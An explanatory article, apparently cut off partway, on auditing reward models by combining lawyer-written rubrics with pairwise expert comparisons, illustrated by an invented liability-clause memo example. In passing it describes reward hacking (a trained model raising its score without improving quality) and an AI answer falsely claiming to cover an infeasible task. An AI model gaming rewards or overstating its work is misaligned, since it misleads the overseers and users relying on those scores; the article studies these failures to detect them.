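# Combining expert rubrics and pairwise preferences to audit reward models

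## The two audit formats and what each leaves out

A reward model is a program that reads a task and an answer and returns a score, where a higher score stands for a better answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model extends those judgments to answers that no person has read.

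An audit of a reward model compares the model's outputs with the judgments of experts whose labels were not used to train it. The experts can score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, or make pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two answers to the same task. Each format records something the other leaves out, which is the reason for trying to combine them.

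### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts from a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number. Labellers compare pairs of answers to the same task and mark one of each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. To get from choices to numbers, developers assume that every answer has a hidden quality q, and that the chance of a labeller picking A over B depends on the gap between the two qualities:

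$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(q_A - q_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses the function σ to convert the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers answer A. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and about 95% when A leads by 3. During training, the reward model's loss on each pair is −log σ(q_chosen − q_rejected). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so minimising it moves the scores towards the ordering that the labellers' choices imply.

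That formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given task changes no predicted choice, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. An auditor can't read much into a score of 4 for a tax memo and 2 for a contract memo, and has to compare scores within the same task. Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

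The model also rests on assumptions that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), often fail in practice. It assumes that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that one number can capture quality, and that a comparison doesn't depend on other comparisons or on who made it. The single-number assumption is especially hard to meet in professional work. A lawyer may like one memo for its accuracy and another for its clarity, but the reward model has to combine both qualities into one score, in whatever proportions the labels imply.

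### Why experts should check, and what they report

Those proportions are worrying when the labellers don't know the field. Someone without legal training can tell whether a memo is readable and looks complete, but probably not whether the main case it relies on is still good law. If the labels contain no information about that, the reward model can't learn it from them, though the language model it is built on may already have learned some law elsewhere. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, list answer length, formatting quirks and labellers' own biases among the surface features that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit.

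Collecting more labels of the same sort doesn't obviously help. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. It adds that reinforcement learning may produce errors that are increasingly hard for people to detect. Non-experts checking a reward model would miss the same errors as the original labellers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines biases in preference models, used both crowdworkers and experts. Crowdworkers judged pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon or flattery. Three experts, who were the paper's own authors, judged pairs that differed in vagueness, because those questions often required domain knowledge.

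None of this shows that any given reward model is wrong about law. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that general-purpose preferences transfer poorly to legal work, but only as a likely explanation for a pattern in its results. An audit can test whether a particular reward model has this problem.

An audit should report how often the reward model agrees with the experts and where it disagrees. Agreement is usually measured as the percentage of pairs in which both prefer the same answer, and random guessing would score 50%. Some reward models are language models that are given both answers together, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. Huang and colleagues therefore run each pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the results.

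The percentage should be reported with how often two experts agree with each other. A reward model that matches an expert on 80% of pairs looks poor if experts match each other on 95%, but about as good as can be expected if they match on 80%. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, finds that few evaluations report how much their human graders agree.

An average also hides any pattern in a reward model's errors. If two reward models each misjudge a fifth of pairs, one at random and the other whenever the better-looking memo relies on bad law, the second does more harm, because training with it will push the language model towards good-looking memos that rely on bad law.

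### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into criteria, also called items, each of them one checkable statement with a weight. The grader marks every criterion as met or not met. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses this form. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, such as an invented citation. It lowers the numerator when the fault is present and is left out of the denominator. A total below zero counts as zero.

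*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault an answer avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a given task, the two formulas rank any two answers in the same order unless the floor at zero changes a score. An audit that only compares which answer scored higher can therefore use either formula, but average scores across tasks will differ.

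*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics written by lawyers and finance professionals. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with whole-number weights between −10 and 10. A weight of 8 or above marks a criterion as essential, meaning that an answer fails without it. Each criterion must test only one thing and be worded so that most readers would mark an answer the same way. Together, the criteria must cover every aspect of a perfect answer.

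A complete rubric is hard to write, and the score leaves out whatever the rubric omits. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to qualities such as analytical depth, creativity and persuasiveness, which experienced readers recognise but find difficult to spell out in advance. A rubric can also miss plain mistakes, because rubric writers list the failures they expect. The marks on separate criteria are less independent than they look, because a grader's overall impression of an answer influences them (the halo effect).

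A rubric's strength is that it records each mark, so anyone can go back and dispute one. Another grader can also apply the same rubric to the next answer. That grader may be an AI judge, a language model that applies a rubric or makes comparisons in place of a person.

### Comparing two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the expert chooses the better of two responses without having to list criteria in advance. A lawyer who never thought to write "the case must still be good law" on a checklist may well notice a bad case when reading the memo and take it into account when choosing.

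A pairwise choice doesn't record the labeller's reason. A single comparison yields at most one bit of information, whereas a five-item rubric applied to two memos yields ten separate marks. Some interfaces let labellers record how much better the winner is, but not why, and Lambert notes that developers often reduce these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. Yang and colleagues observe that once many choices have been combined into a ranking or a set of fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the result is even harder to audit or break down into reusable criteria.

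Pairwise comparisons are also relative. Nagl objects that they rank an answer against others without giving it a grade that holds when the others change. The winner of a pair may be a bad memo that beat a worse one.

The two formats can produce different rankings, as Yang and colleagues found with practising attorneys, so an auditor can't simply choose the cheaper one.

### Two memos: an invented example

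In an invented case that later sections return to, a client wants to know whether a clause limiting a supplier's liability would hold up in court. Two AI-written memos answer the question, and a lawyer grades both against a five-item rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the enforceability of the clause as the decisive issue | 3 | met | met |
| Works out what the client could recover if the clause fails | 3 | not met | met |
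| Cites at least one appellate decision on such clauses | 2 | met | met |
| Sets out the supplier's best counter-argument | 1 | met | not met |
| Recommends a next step | 1 | not met | met |
| **Weight earned** | **10** | **6** | **9** |

Memo A scores 0.6 and memo B scores 0.9. The reward model also ranks B higher, giving A 1.0 and B 2.1. That gap of 1.1 corresponds to a prediction that a labeller would pick B three times out of four.

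When asked only which memo is better, the expert picks A, because memo B rests its conclusion on a case that a higher court has since overruled. A client who relied on memo B would go to court with an argument that no longer holds. Memo A is less detailed, but the case it cites is still valid. No rubric item covers this difference. The third requires only an appellate decision on such clauses, so memo B's overruled case satisfies it.

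An auditor using only the rubric would count this pair in the reward model's favor, because the expert's marks and the reward model both rank B first. An auditor using only the comparison would correctly count it as a miss, but would record only that the expert preferred A. Someone reading that record later couldn't tell whether the expert's choice was based on the overruled case, the counter-argument in memo A, or a dislike of B's prose. After a few hundred such pairs, the auditor would have a good estimate of the miss rate but little idea what to fix. Meanwhile, a language model in training would get higher rewards for memos like B, which encourages gaming, where the model raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

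### Coverage gaps and grading errors

The overruled case exposes a coverage gap, meaning that experts care about a quality no rubric item checks. A grading error looks the same in the results, but it happens when the rubric has the relevant item and the grader marks it wrongly.

Change the third criterion to "cites at least one appellate decision that is still good law", and suppose the grader doesn't look the case up and marks memo B as meeting it. B still gets 9 and the expert still prefers A, yet now the rubric contains the right check and the marking is at fault. A careful regrade takes B down to 7. (That still beats A's 6, as it happens. The item would be there, with the correct mark, and its weight would be too small for an error that sinks the memo.)

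Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two causes, using AI judges throughout. They call the grading error "verifier failure", where the verifier is the AI judge that applies the rubric during training. To find it, they have a stronger panel of judges re-mark the same answers with the same rubric. Their other category, "rubric-design limitations", is somewhat broader than a coverage gap because it would also include badly set weights. To find these limitations, they give the same answers to strong judges with the rubric and to strong judges without it, and look for answers that win with the rubric but lose without it.

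The same logic should apply to human experts. However, experts often disagree, so one expert's choice against the rubric is worth investigating but doesn't yet establish a gap.

The right fix depends on the cause. More careful graders would correct the grading error but not the gap in the rubric, because even a perfect grader would give memo B 9 out of 10 on the original list. Adding an item would close the gap, but graders would still need to look up the cases. Vague wording can make the two causes impossible to tell apart. If the third criterion had asked for "relevant authority", one lawyer would have marked the overruled case as irrelevant and another would have accepted it, and it would be hard to tell whether the rubric or the grader was at fault.

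Auditors can combine the two formats in three ways. In a rubric-anchored comparison, the expert looks at the rubric while picking the better of two answers, either overall or on each item. In a rubric-free comparison, the expert picks the better answer without looking at the rubric, then scores both answers against it. Auditors can also revise the rubric by turning recurring disagreements and missed failures into new items, then test the new version on held-out pairs, which are compared answers they set aside during the revision.

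## Comparing two answers with the rubric in view

A rubric-anchored comparison is meant to produce a choice that can reflect qualities nobody wrote down, along with some record of what the choice was based on. Yang and colleagues also suggest that rubrics could support comparisons. The quality of the record depends on how much the expert has to fill in.

### The rubric as a reading aid

The simplest version adds the rubric to an ordinary pairwise comparison. In the liability-clause example, the lawyer reads the client's question, the five-item rubric and the two memos, without being told which system wrote each memo. The lawyer then records one verdict (A is better, B is better, or they are equally good) and a short explanation.

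The lawyer doesn't have to follow the rubric. If memo B satisfies more items but relies on an overruled case, the lawyer can choose memo A. The drawback is that the verdict looks the same whether the lawyer weighed the rubric and rejected its answer or barely glanced at it, so the auditor can only tell which happened from the lawyer's explanation.

Software should randomise the order of the memos separately for each pair, so that a habit of favouring the first one evens out. Huang and colleagues repeat each pair in the reverse order with reward models. This works badly with people, who remember what they have just read, so it makes more sense to give the reverse order to a second expert. The auditor also has to decide in advance whether to allow ties and how to count them. Forcing a choice between equally good memos adds noise, but allowing ties lets a tired expert avoid a hard choice.

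OpenAI ran expert comparisons of this general kind for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation received a work request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals. They ranked the work and wrote detailed justifications. The main results cover 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each AI model. Comparisons took over an hour on average.

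Accounts differ on whether these experts used rubrics. Axios, in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), reported that they compared the work "using detailed rubrics". OpenAI, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), credits the task writers' rubrics with adding "consistency and transparency" to grading, but doesn't say who saw them while grading. The paper suggests that the experts didn't use them. In a later version, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts ranked the work by how well it fulfilled the request, given the reference files. They describe giving a rubric to the automated grader, an AI judge that also received the request, the files and two pieces of work, and picked the better piece. People trained in rubric writing drafted these rubrics, and an expert from the task's occupation reviewed them. An AI model then suggested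 refinements, and an expert rubric writer checked every revision.

According to the GDPval paper, human experts compared answers without a rubric, while the AI judge used one. The AI judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures can't show what the rubric contributed, because the judge and the experts also differ in many other ways.

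The agreement measure also gives partial credit for ties. Patwardhan and colleagues code a win for the AI model's work as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and define agreement as one minus the gap between two graders' codes. If one expert calls a tie and another calls a win, they therefore count as half agreeing. A grader who always answered "tie" would score at least 50%, so 66% and 71% both indicate less agreement than they seem to.

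The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognises the model behind an answer may be swayed by its reputation. An audit of a reward model faces the same risk when the answers come from well-known systems.

Patwardhan and colleagues used an AI model to sort the written justifications into types of failure. For GPT-5, the most common was leaving out required content, at 5.4% of all samples, while factual errors made up 2.2%. They also asked other experts to review a set of tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. About 29% of the new ratings called GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic, and 23% said it was the better of the two. A preference label alone would not have shown how serious the losses were or how often another expert would reverse them.

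In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a rubric adds, though with AI judges. They collected 1,147 pairs from existing preference datasets, selecting difficult ones. In many of them, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Two annotators, who saw the instruction but neither answer, independently wrote yes/no items for each task, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most tasks ended up with four to six items.

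AI judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they generated, or with the expert-written one. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the judge's choice matched the human preference label.

| AI judge | No rubric | Self-generated rubric | Expert-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
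| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below chance, as one might expect on a benchmark that favours pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Ordinary pairs would leave less room for improvement. Still, the expert-written items were far more useful than the generated ones. Given just two expert items, chosen at random for each task, another judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% using a full rubric it had generated itself. Even the best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 54% of the experts' items.

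Newer models may well write better rubrics than these did. It's also unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to people. An experienced lawyer already knows that a long, well-formatted memo can be wrong, so a rubric may improve their judgment less.

### A verdict on each criterion

An auditor who wants a fuller record can ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. The lawyer sees the same materials but records, for each criterion, whether A is better, B is better or there is no difference. Software combines the verdicts using the rubric's weights.

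Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use a finer scale, from −2 to 2, and take a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is the weight of criterion k and v is the verdict on that criterion, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. A positive s means A wins. Their judge is an AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for a person's verdicts.

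The table shows two ways to apply this to the two memos. The lawyer first considers only whether each memo meets the item, then which memo meets it better and by how much.

| Criterion | Weight | Which memo meets it? | Which memo does it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceability as the decisive issue | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| What the client could recover | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Appellate decision on such clauses | 2 | 0 | +2 |
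| Supplier's best counter-argument | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Next step | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **−0.3** | **+0.1** |

In the first column of verdicts, B leads by 0.3, the same as the gap between the memos' rubric scores. In the second column, the lawyer rates A much better on the appellate decision because memo B's case is no longer good law, and A wins. A comparison can show that one memo does something better than the other, even when both technically satisfy the rubric item.

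That win is fragile, though. If the lawyer had marked B's lead on the recoverable amount as −2, the average would be −0.2 and B would win again. This can happen because a weighted average lets a memo's strengths elsewhere make up for an error that should disqualify it.

Zhang and colleagues saw AI judges make this trade even with sound expert-written rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete, directly usable code replacement. The judge noted that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. An auditor can guard against this by marking some criteria as binding, so that an answer that fails one loses to an answer that passes it, whatever their average scores. If both fail, the form needs a "neither is acceptable" option, because picking a winner would hide the fact that both failed.

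The lawyer needs to be able to override the result, because a binding criterion only helps if somebody thought to write it. The safest sequence is to collect the verdicts on the criteria, then collect an overall choice, and then show the weighted average. A lawyer who could watch the average change while marking might adjust the marks until the preferred memo came out ahead. If the overall choice and the average disagree, the lawyer either keeps the choice and gives a reason or changes it, and the auditor stores both versions.

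Ties need a rule at both levels. A verdict of "no difference" adds nothing to the numerator, but its weight still counts in the denominator, so a pair with many such verdicts scores near zero. The auditor should decide beforehand how close to zero counts as an overall tie. Without a rule, the judge may break ties on grounds outside the rubric. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers about hydration satisfied every item on an expert-written rubric, and the AI judge chose between them by how well each fitted "healthy hydration practices". That might be a good reason to prefer one answer, but it isn't part of the rubric, so an auditor should record it separately.

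Experts may not judge each criterion independently, even when the form lists them separately. Because of the halo effect, a lawyer who likes memo B's clear structure may also rate it higher on legal content. Shuffling the order of the criteria for each expert at least keeps the same first impression from always influencing the same later criteria. Giving different criteria to different lawyers would help more, but every one of them would have to read both memos. Auditors can also check whether unrelated criteria nearly always favour the same memo, but this pattern doesn't prove a halo effect, because a careful author tends to do many things well.

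The weights matter as much as the verdicts, and they can be estimated from comparisons instead of guessed by an expert. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-written literature surveys in ten academic disciplines, with rubrics for outline, content and references that are specific to each discipline. An AI judge scores each survey from 1 to 5 on every aspect. Separately, the AI model Gemini-3-Pro, standing in for experts, compares surveys in pairs and sees each pair in both orders.

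Guo and colleagues then fit a Bradley–Terry model in which a weighted sum of aspect scores takes the place of an answer's hidden quality:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j)\big), \qquad \mathbf{w} \ge 0$$

The vector x holds a survey's aspect scores, and w holds the weights, which can't be negative. An aspect tends to get a large weight if winning surveys consistently score higher on it than losing ones, and it gets a weight near zero if it doesn't separate the two. A penalty in the fit keeps the weights from growing too large. The weights come from an AI model's preferences, so it was sensible for Guo and colleagues to validate the resulting rubrics against the judgments of 30 PhD-level experts from all ten disciplines.

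Fitted weights can't close a coverage gap, and they could hide one. Suppose lawyers keep choosing memos that rely on valid cases, and those memos also set out the supplier's counter-argument more often. No rubric item covers whether a case is still good law, so the fit would raise the weight on counter-arguments. The rubric would then predict the lawyers' choices better, but for the wrong reason. A language model trained on it would learn to write more counter-arguments and could still cite outdated cases as often as before.

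### A rubric written for the pair

A fixed rubric misses the overruled case because its writer didn't foresee it. Someone who wrote the criteria with both memos open would be more likely to catch it. Jia and colleagues have built a system based on that idea, again with an AI judge.

The system starts from a standing guideline, called a meta-rubric, that sets out how to write criteria, what to prioritise and which failures are never acceptable. For each pair, the judge first lists the meaningful differences between the two answers. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. The system computes the weighted average of these scores outside the judge, so anyone can inspect the steps that led to the result.

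The whole process runs twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the same answer wins both times, the system keeps the preference, and if the results contradict each other, it labels the pair "Same". Across four public benchmarks, the largest Qwen judge labelled between 6.3% and 20.1% of pairs "Same". The lowest rate was on JudgeBench, a test of hard reasoning problems, and the highest was on a set of Chinese-language user preferences. When the system was supplying rewards for training, the proportion rose from about 30% to 45%. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher rate to answers from a single model being more alike than the answers in benchmarks.

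Discarding pairs labeled "Same" is reasonable for training. In an audit, though, the label may mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge is following their position on the screen. Position bias is a defect in the judge, so the auditor should count verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped separately from true ties.

Writing criteria for the pair improved accuracy. On RewardBench v2, a general test of reward models, the full system matched the correct preference 90.7% of the time. When the judge saw only the task while writing its criteria, accuracy fell to 86.2%. On the Chinese-language set, it fell from 82.3% to 75.5%. When the judge saw both answers but didn't list their differences first, accuracy was 88.9% and 80.6% respectively. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing the answers, and a smaller part from listing the differences.

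Zhang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about how to write a rubric. They hid the answers from their annotators so that nobody could tailor the criteria to a favoured answer. Jia and colleagues concede that their judge may form a preference as soon as both answers are visible. They say that listing differences first reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The choice of a single weight can decide which memo wins. Suppose the lawyer writes four criteria for the pair. Memo A is better on the counter-argument, which has a weight of 1, and on whether the cited case is still good law, which has no weight yet. Memo B is better on the recoverable amount, with a weight of 3, and on the next step, with a weight of 1. If each verdict counts as one step in either direction, B gets 4 points and A gets 1 plus the missing weight, so A wins if that weight is above 3. A lawyer who already prefers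 A will probably find 5 a natural choice, and the rubric is then only a record of a decision the lawyer had already made.

That can still be useful, since the auditor learns why the lawyer preferred A, but it isn't independent support for the verdict. To get some independence, an auditor could have one expert list the differences and write the weighted criteria, and another give the verdicts. The meta-rubric could also fix in advance how much weight a fatal legal error gets.

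An expert working this way records the differences, the criteria, their weights and the verdicts. The expert needs an override less often, because they can add a missing criterion before scoring. For the order check, a second expert can compare the same answers in reverse order. If the two experts disagree, the cause may be the order or a difference of opinion, and the auditor would need many pairs to separate the two causes.

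Results from pair-specific rubrics are also hard to combine. With a fixed rubric, an auditor can report how often the reward model went wrong on pairs where one memo had the better authorities. If every pair has its own criteria, someone has to group similar criteria before counting errors this way. Writing criteria for each pair also adds time to a comparison that may already take an hour.

### When the rubric misleads the expert

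The main objection to showing experts the rubric is that they may overlook errors it doesn't cover. A lawyer using the five-item list might see that memo B cites an appellate decision, tick the item and never look the case up. The same lawyer might have checked the case when reading without a list. The comparison would then miss the error it was supposed to catch. Worse, the lawyer's choice would agree with the rubric score, and the auditor could take that agreement as confirmation of the score.

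Zhang and colleagues give an example with an AI judge. A user asked for code that would convert any SQL database query to MongoDB, which isn't realistic. The expert-written rubric required an answer to acknowledge this and say which cases it would handle. The AI-generated rubric required full coverage and had no item about whether the task was feasible. With that rubric, the judge rejected an honest answer that covered part of the task and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything.

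In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much a bad rubric can harm an AI judge's performance. They trained two small judges, one based on the language model Tulu3 and one on Qwen3, and tested them on pairs of answers where the worse answer was more polished. For each pair, the judge's underlying model wrote five rubrics. GPT-5 rated these from 1 to 5 on how well they captured the point of the task and separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The comparison used 300 pairs that each had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor one (rated 1 or 2).

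With no rubric, the Tulu3 judge was right on 50.3% of pairs and the Qwen3 judge on 61.0%. Poor rubrics lowered these figures to 39.6% and 49.3%, and good ones raised them to 58.5% and 74.7%. A rubric picked at random made little difference. The result is partly due to how GPT-5 rated the rubrics, because its ratings took into account whether a rubric separated the right answer from the wrong one. Even so, the drop shows that poor rubrics led the judges to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

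This evidence comes from small AI judges and may not hold for human experts. An experienced lawyer has more knowledge to draw on when a checklist is bad, but may still rely on the checklist at the end of a long grading session.

The usual reply to the objection is to let the expert explicitly override the rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara built something similar for AI judges, training one model to write helpful rubrics and another to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. If the second model labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and judges the pair again without one. Across four benchmarks, the Qwen3 version averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge with no rubric and 75.6% for one given self-generated rubrics without this option. The corresponding averages for Tulu3 were 58.3%, 55.0% and 52.8%. Training also improved the rubrics, so the gains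 don't all come from rejecting bad ones.

A human expert who overrides the rubric should give a written reason that points to something in the answer, such as "the case in section 2 has been overruled". An auditor can check that claim, but there is very little to check in "A is more persuasive". Experts should also have to write a reason when they agree with the rubric, as GDPval's experts did for every choice. Otherwise only overriding takes extra work, and busy experts will tend to go along with the score.

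An override can only correct errors that the expert notices. If the rubric kept the lawyer from looking up the case, the lawyer will have nothing to write. A low rate of overrides could therefore mean that the rubric is excellent or that the experts have stopped looking beyond it. To find out which, the auditor needs some comparisons made without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used this kind of check with AI judges to expose gaming.

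This evidence doesn't establish how strongly a rubric sways human experts. *RubricBench* and *C2* compare judgments with and without a rubric, but the judges are AI models. GDPval uses human experts, but it doesn't compare their choices on the same pairs with and without a rubric. An auditor could test the effect by taking pairs of memos, adding an error that the rubric doesn't cover to one memo in each pair, and randomly assigning lawyers to compare the memos with or without the rubric. If the lawyers who had the rubric chose the flawed memo more often, that would show that the rubric had led them to overlook errors it doesn't cover.

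## Comparing first and scoring the checklist afterwards

A rubric may keep experts from noticing what it leaves out, so an auditor can ask them to choose the better of two answers before showing them the rubric, then have them score both answers against it. This gives the auditor a choice that the rubric can't have influenced, along with scores for both answers on every rubric item.

### The sequence

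In the liability-clause example, the lawyer receives the client's question and the two memos in random order. The lawyer doesn't see the rubric, the reward model's scores or the names of the systems that wrote the memos. The lawyer chooses memo A and writes a sentence explaining that memo B relies on an overruled case. The software then locks both entries. The lawyer can record any second thoughts in a separate field, so the auditor can still see the original choice.

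The lawyer then sees the rubric and marks memo A on all five items, then memo B. The software adds up the weights, giving A 6 and B 9. The auditor now has the lawyer's choice of A, a score that favours B, and a written reason that matches no item on the rubric.

The lawyer could instead mark both memos on one item before moving to the next. This makes it easier to apply each item consistently, but it turns the second pass into another comparison. The auditor would then lose the separate judgment of each memo that a rubric is supposed to supply.

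The first pass is rubric-free only if the lawyer doesn't already know the rubric. Audits often include several pairs of answers to the same question, and a lawyer who has scored one pair knows the rubric items for the others, so it makes sense to finish every comparison on a task before scoring any of its answers. Rubrics for similar tasks also resemble each other, so a lawyer who has graded contract memos for a week will have a rough checklist in mind. The auditor can't prevent this, but can record how many rubrics each lawyer has seen and check whether later choices agree more with the rubric scores.

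### Why the choice comes first

The most direct evidence on scoring order comes from school essays. In *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, Singer and LeMahieu (2011) had teachers mark 257 middle-school essays on a six-point scale. One group gave each essay an overall score and then separate scores for six traits, such as organisation and word choice. A second group scored the traits first. A third group gave only the overall score, and a fourth gave only the trait scores.

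Teachers who gave only an overall score averaged 2.79. Those who gave it before the trait scores averaged 2.77, and those who gave it afterwards averaged 3.00. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that teachers look for evidence of accomplishment, and that going through six traits gives them more chances to find it. They also asked eight teachers to think aloud while marking. In one transcript, the teacher spends two pages on the trait scores and then one sentence on the overall score.

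This result is uncertain, though, because the traits-first group also gave higher trait scores than the teachers who scored only traits (3.22 against 2.88 for ideas). Order can't easily explain that difference, since both groups started with the traits. The traits-first group had only six teachers, and they may simply have been lenient. There is firmer evidence that teachers seem to give much the same overall score whether they give it alone or just before the trait scores. Asking a lawyer to choose first and score a rubric afterwards therefore probably does little harm to the choice.

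A general rise in scores would also matter less in a comparison, because it would raise both memos' scores. But the rise could be uneven and favor memo B, which meets four of the five items, while memo A meets three. A lawyer who has just ticked off the items has more to give B credit for.

The lock addresses a different problem: people like their judgments to agree. One teacher who gave the overall score first said this made her second-guess the later scores: "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match." A lawyer who chose memo A, then gave it 6 points and memo B 9, would feel the same pressure and without a lock could quietly switch the choice to B.

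### How the choice can colour the marks

After locking the choice, the lawyer can still adjust the marks to fit it. Having rejected memo B over the overruled case, the lawyer might mark "cites at least one appellate decision" as not met, although the memo does cite one. The lawyer might also give memo A credit for a next step that it only hints at. B would drop from 9 to 7, A would rise from 6 to 7, and the conflict that exposed the coverage gap would disappear. Even an honest lawyer can easily read an item generously or strictly with the conclusion already in mind.

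This is one form of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives a typical case from the evaluation of AI-written text, in which readers judge a passage truthful because they find it fluent. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowdworkers who rated several criteria at once gave scores that bunched together, which the paper treats as a likely sign of the same effect.

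Scores could also bunch because the criteria really are correlated. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) separated the two explanations in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* by having four groups of raters each score a different trait of the same 2,000 student essays, while a fifth group scored all four traits. Correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when different people scored them, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when one person scored them all. For idea development and organisation, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

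The essays were the same, so the rise in correlations points to a halo effect, although Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random. More careful marking can't explain the rise, because raters who scored all four traits agreed with each other slightly less on every trait, and noisier marks would normally lower the correlations.

AI judges show the effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly marks on separate traits correlated after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's general quality. The average correlation was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. According to the paper, such figures should not be compared between studies, because the same human raters' correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. To measure the halo effect in a particular audit, an auditor needs a baseline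 from that audit, such as some memos on which different lawyers mark different items.

### Giving the second pass to another expert

A second lawyer who scores both memos without knowing the first lawyer's choice can't adjust the scores to fit it. But using two lawyers makes conflicts harder to interpret. If one lawyer does both tasks, choosing A but giving B the higher score, the two formats have produced different answers. With two lawyers, the same result may just mean that they disagree about the memos, which happens often, as it did with GDPval's experts.

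The second lawyer also has to read everything from the start, without the first lawyer's findings. Suppose the rubric does ask whether the cited case is still good law. The first lawyer has already looked it up and will mark the item correctly, while the second may not check.

A reasonable compromise is to have the same lawyer compare each pair and then score it, and to have a second lawyer also score a random fifth of the pairs. If the first lawyers' marks match their own choices far more often than the second lawyers' marks match those same choices, the choices probably influenced some of the first lawyers' marks. Some of the extra agreement would be legitimate, since a lawyer who values a good counter-argument will value it both when comparing and when scoring, so the difference is closer to an upper limit on that influence than an estimate of it.

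### Lawyers using each format

None of these experiments had experts compare two AI answers and then score them. JudgmentBench, by Yang and colleagues, comes closest, with both comparisons and scores from a single pool of lawyers. It uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection of law-firm assignments from the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include analysing a motion to dismiss and revising an indemnification clause, and each has an expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 items.

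Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt asked for the same level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The differences between levels were deliberately modest. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared answers to the same task and preferred excellent to good 69 times out of 100, and good to intermediate 67 times.

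Fifty-one practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience took part. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated formats between tasks, so none used both on the same task. The comparisons didn't allow ties, and comments were optional. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

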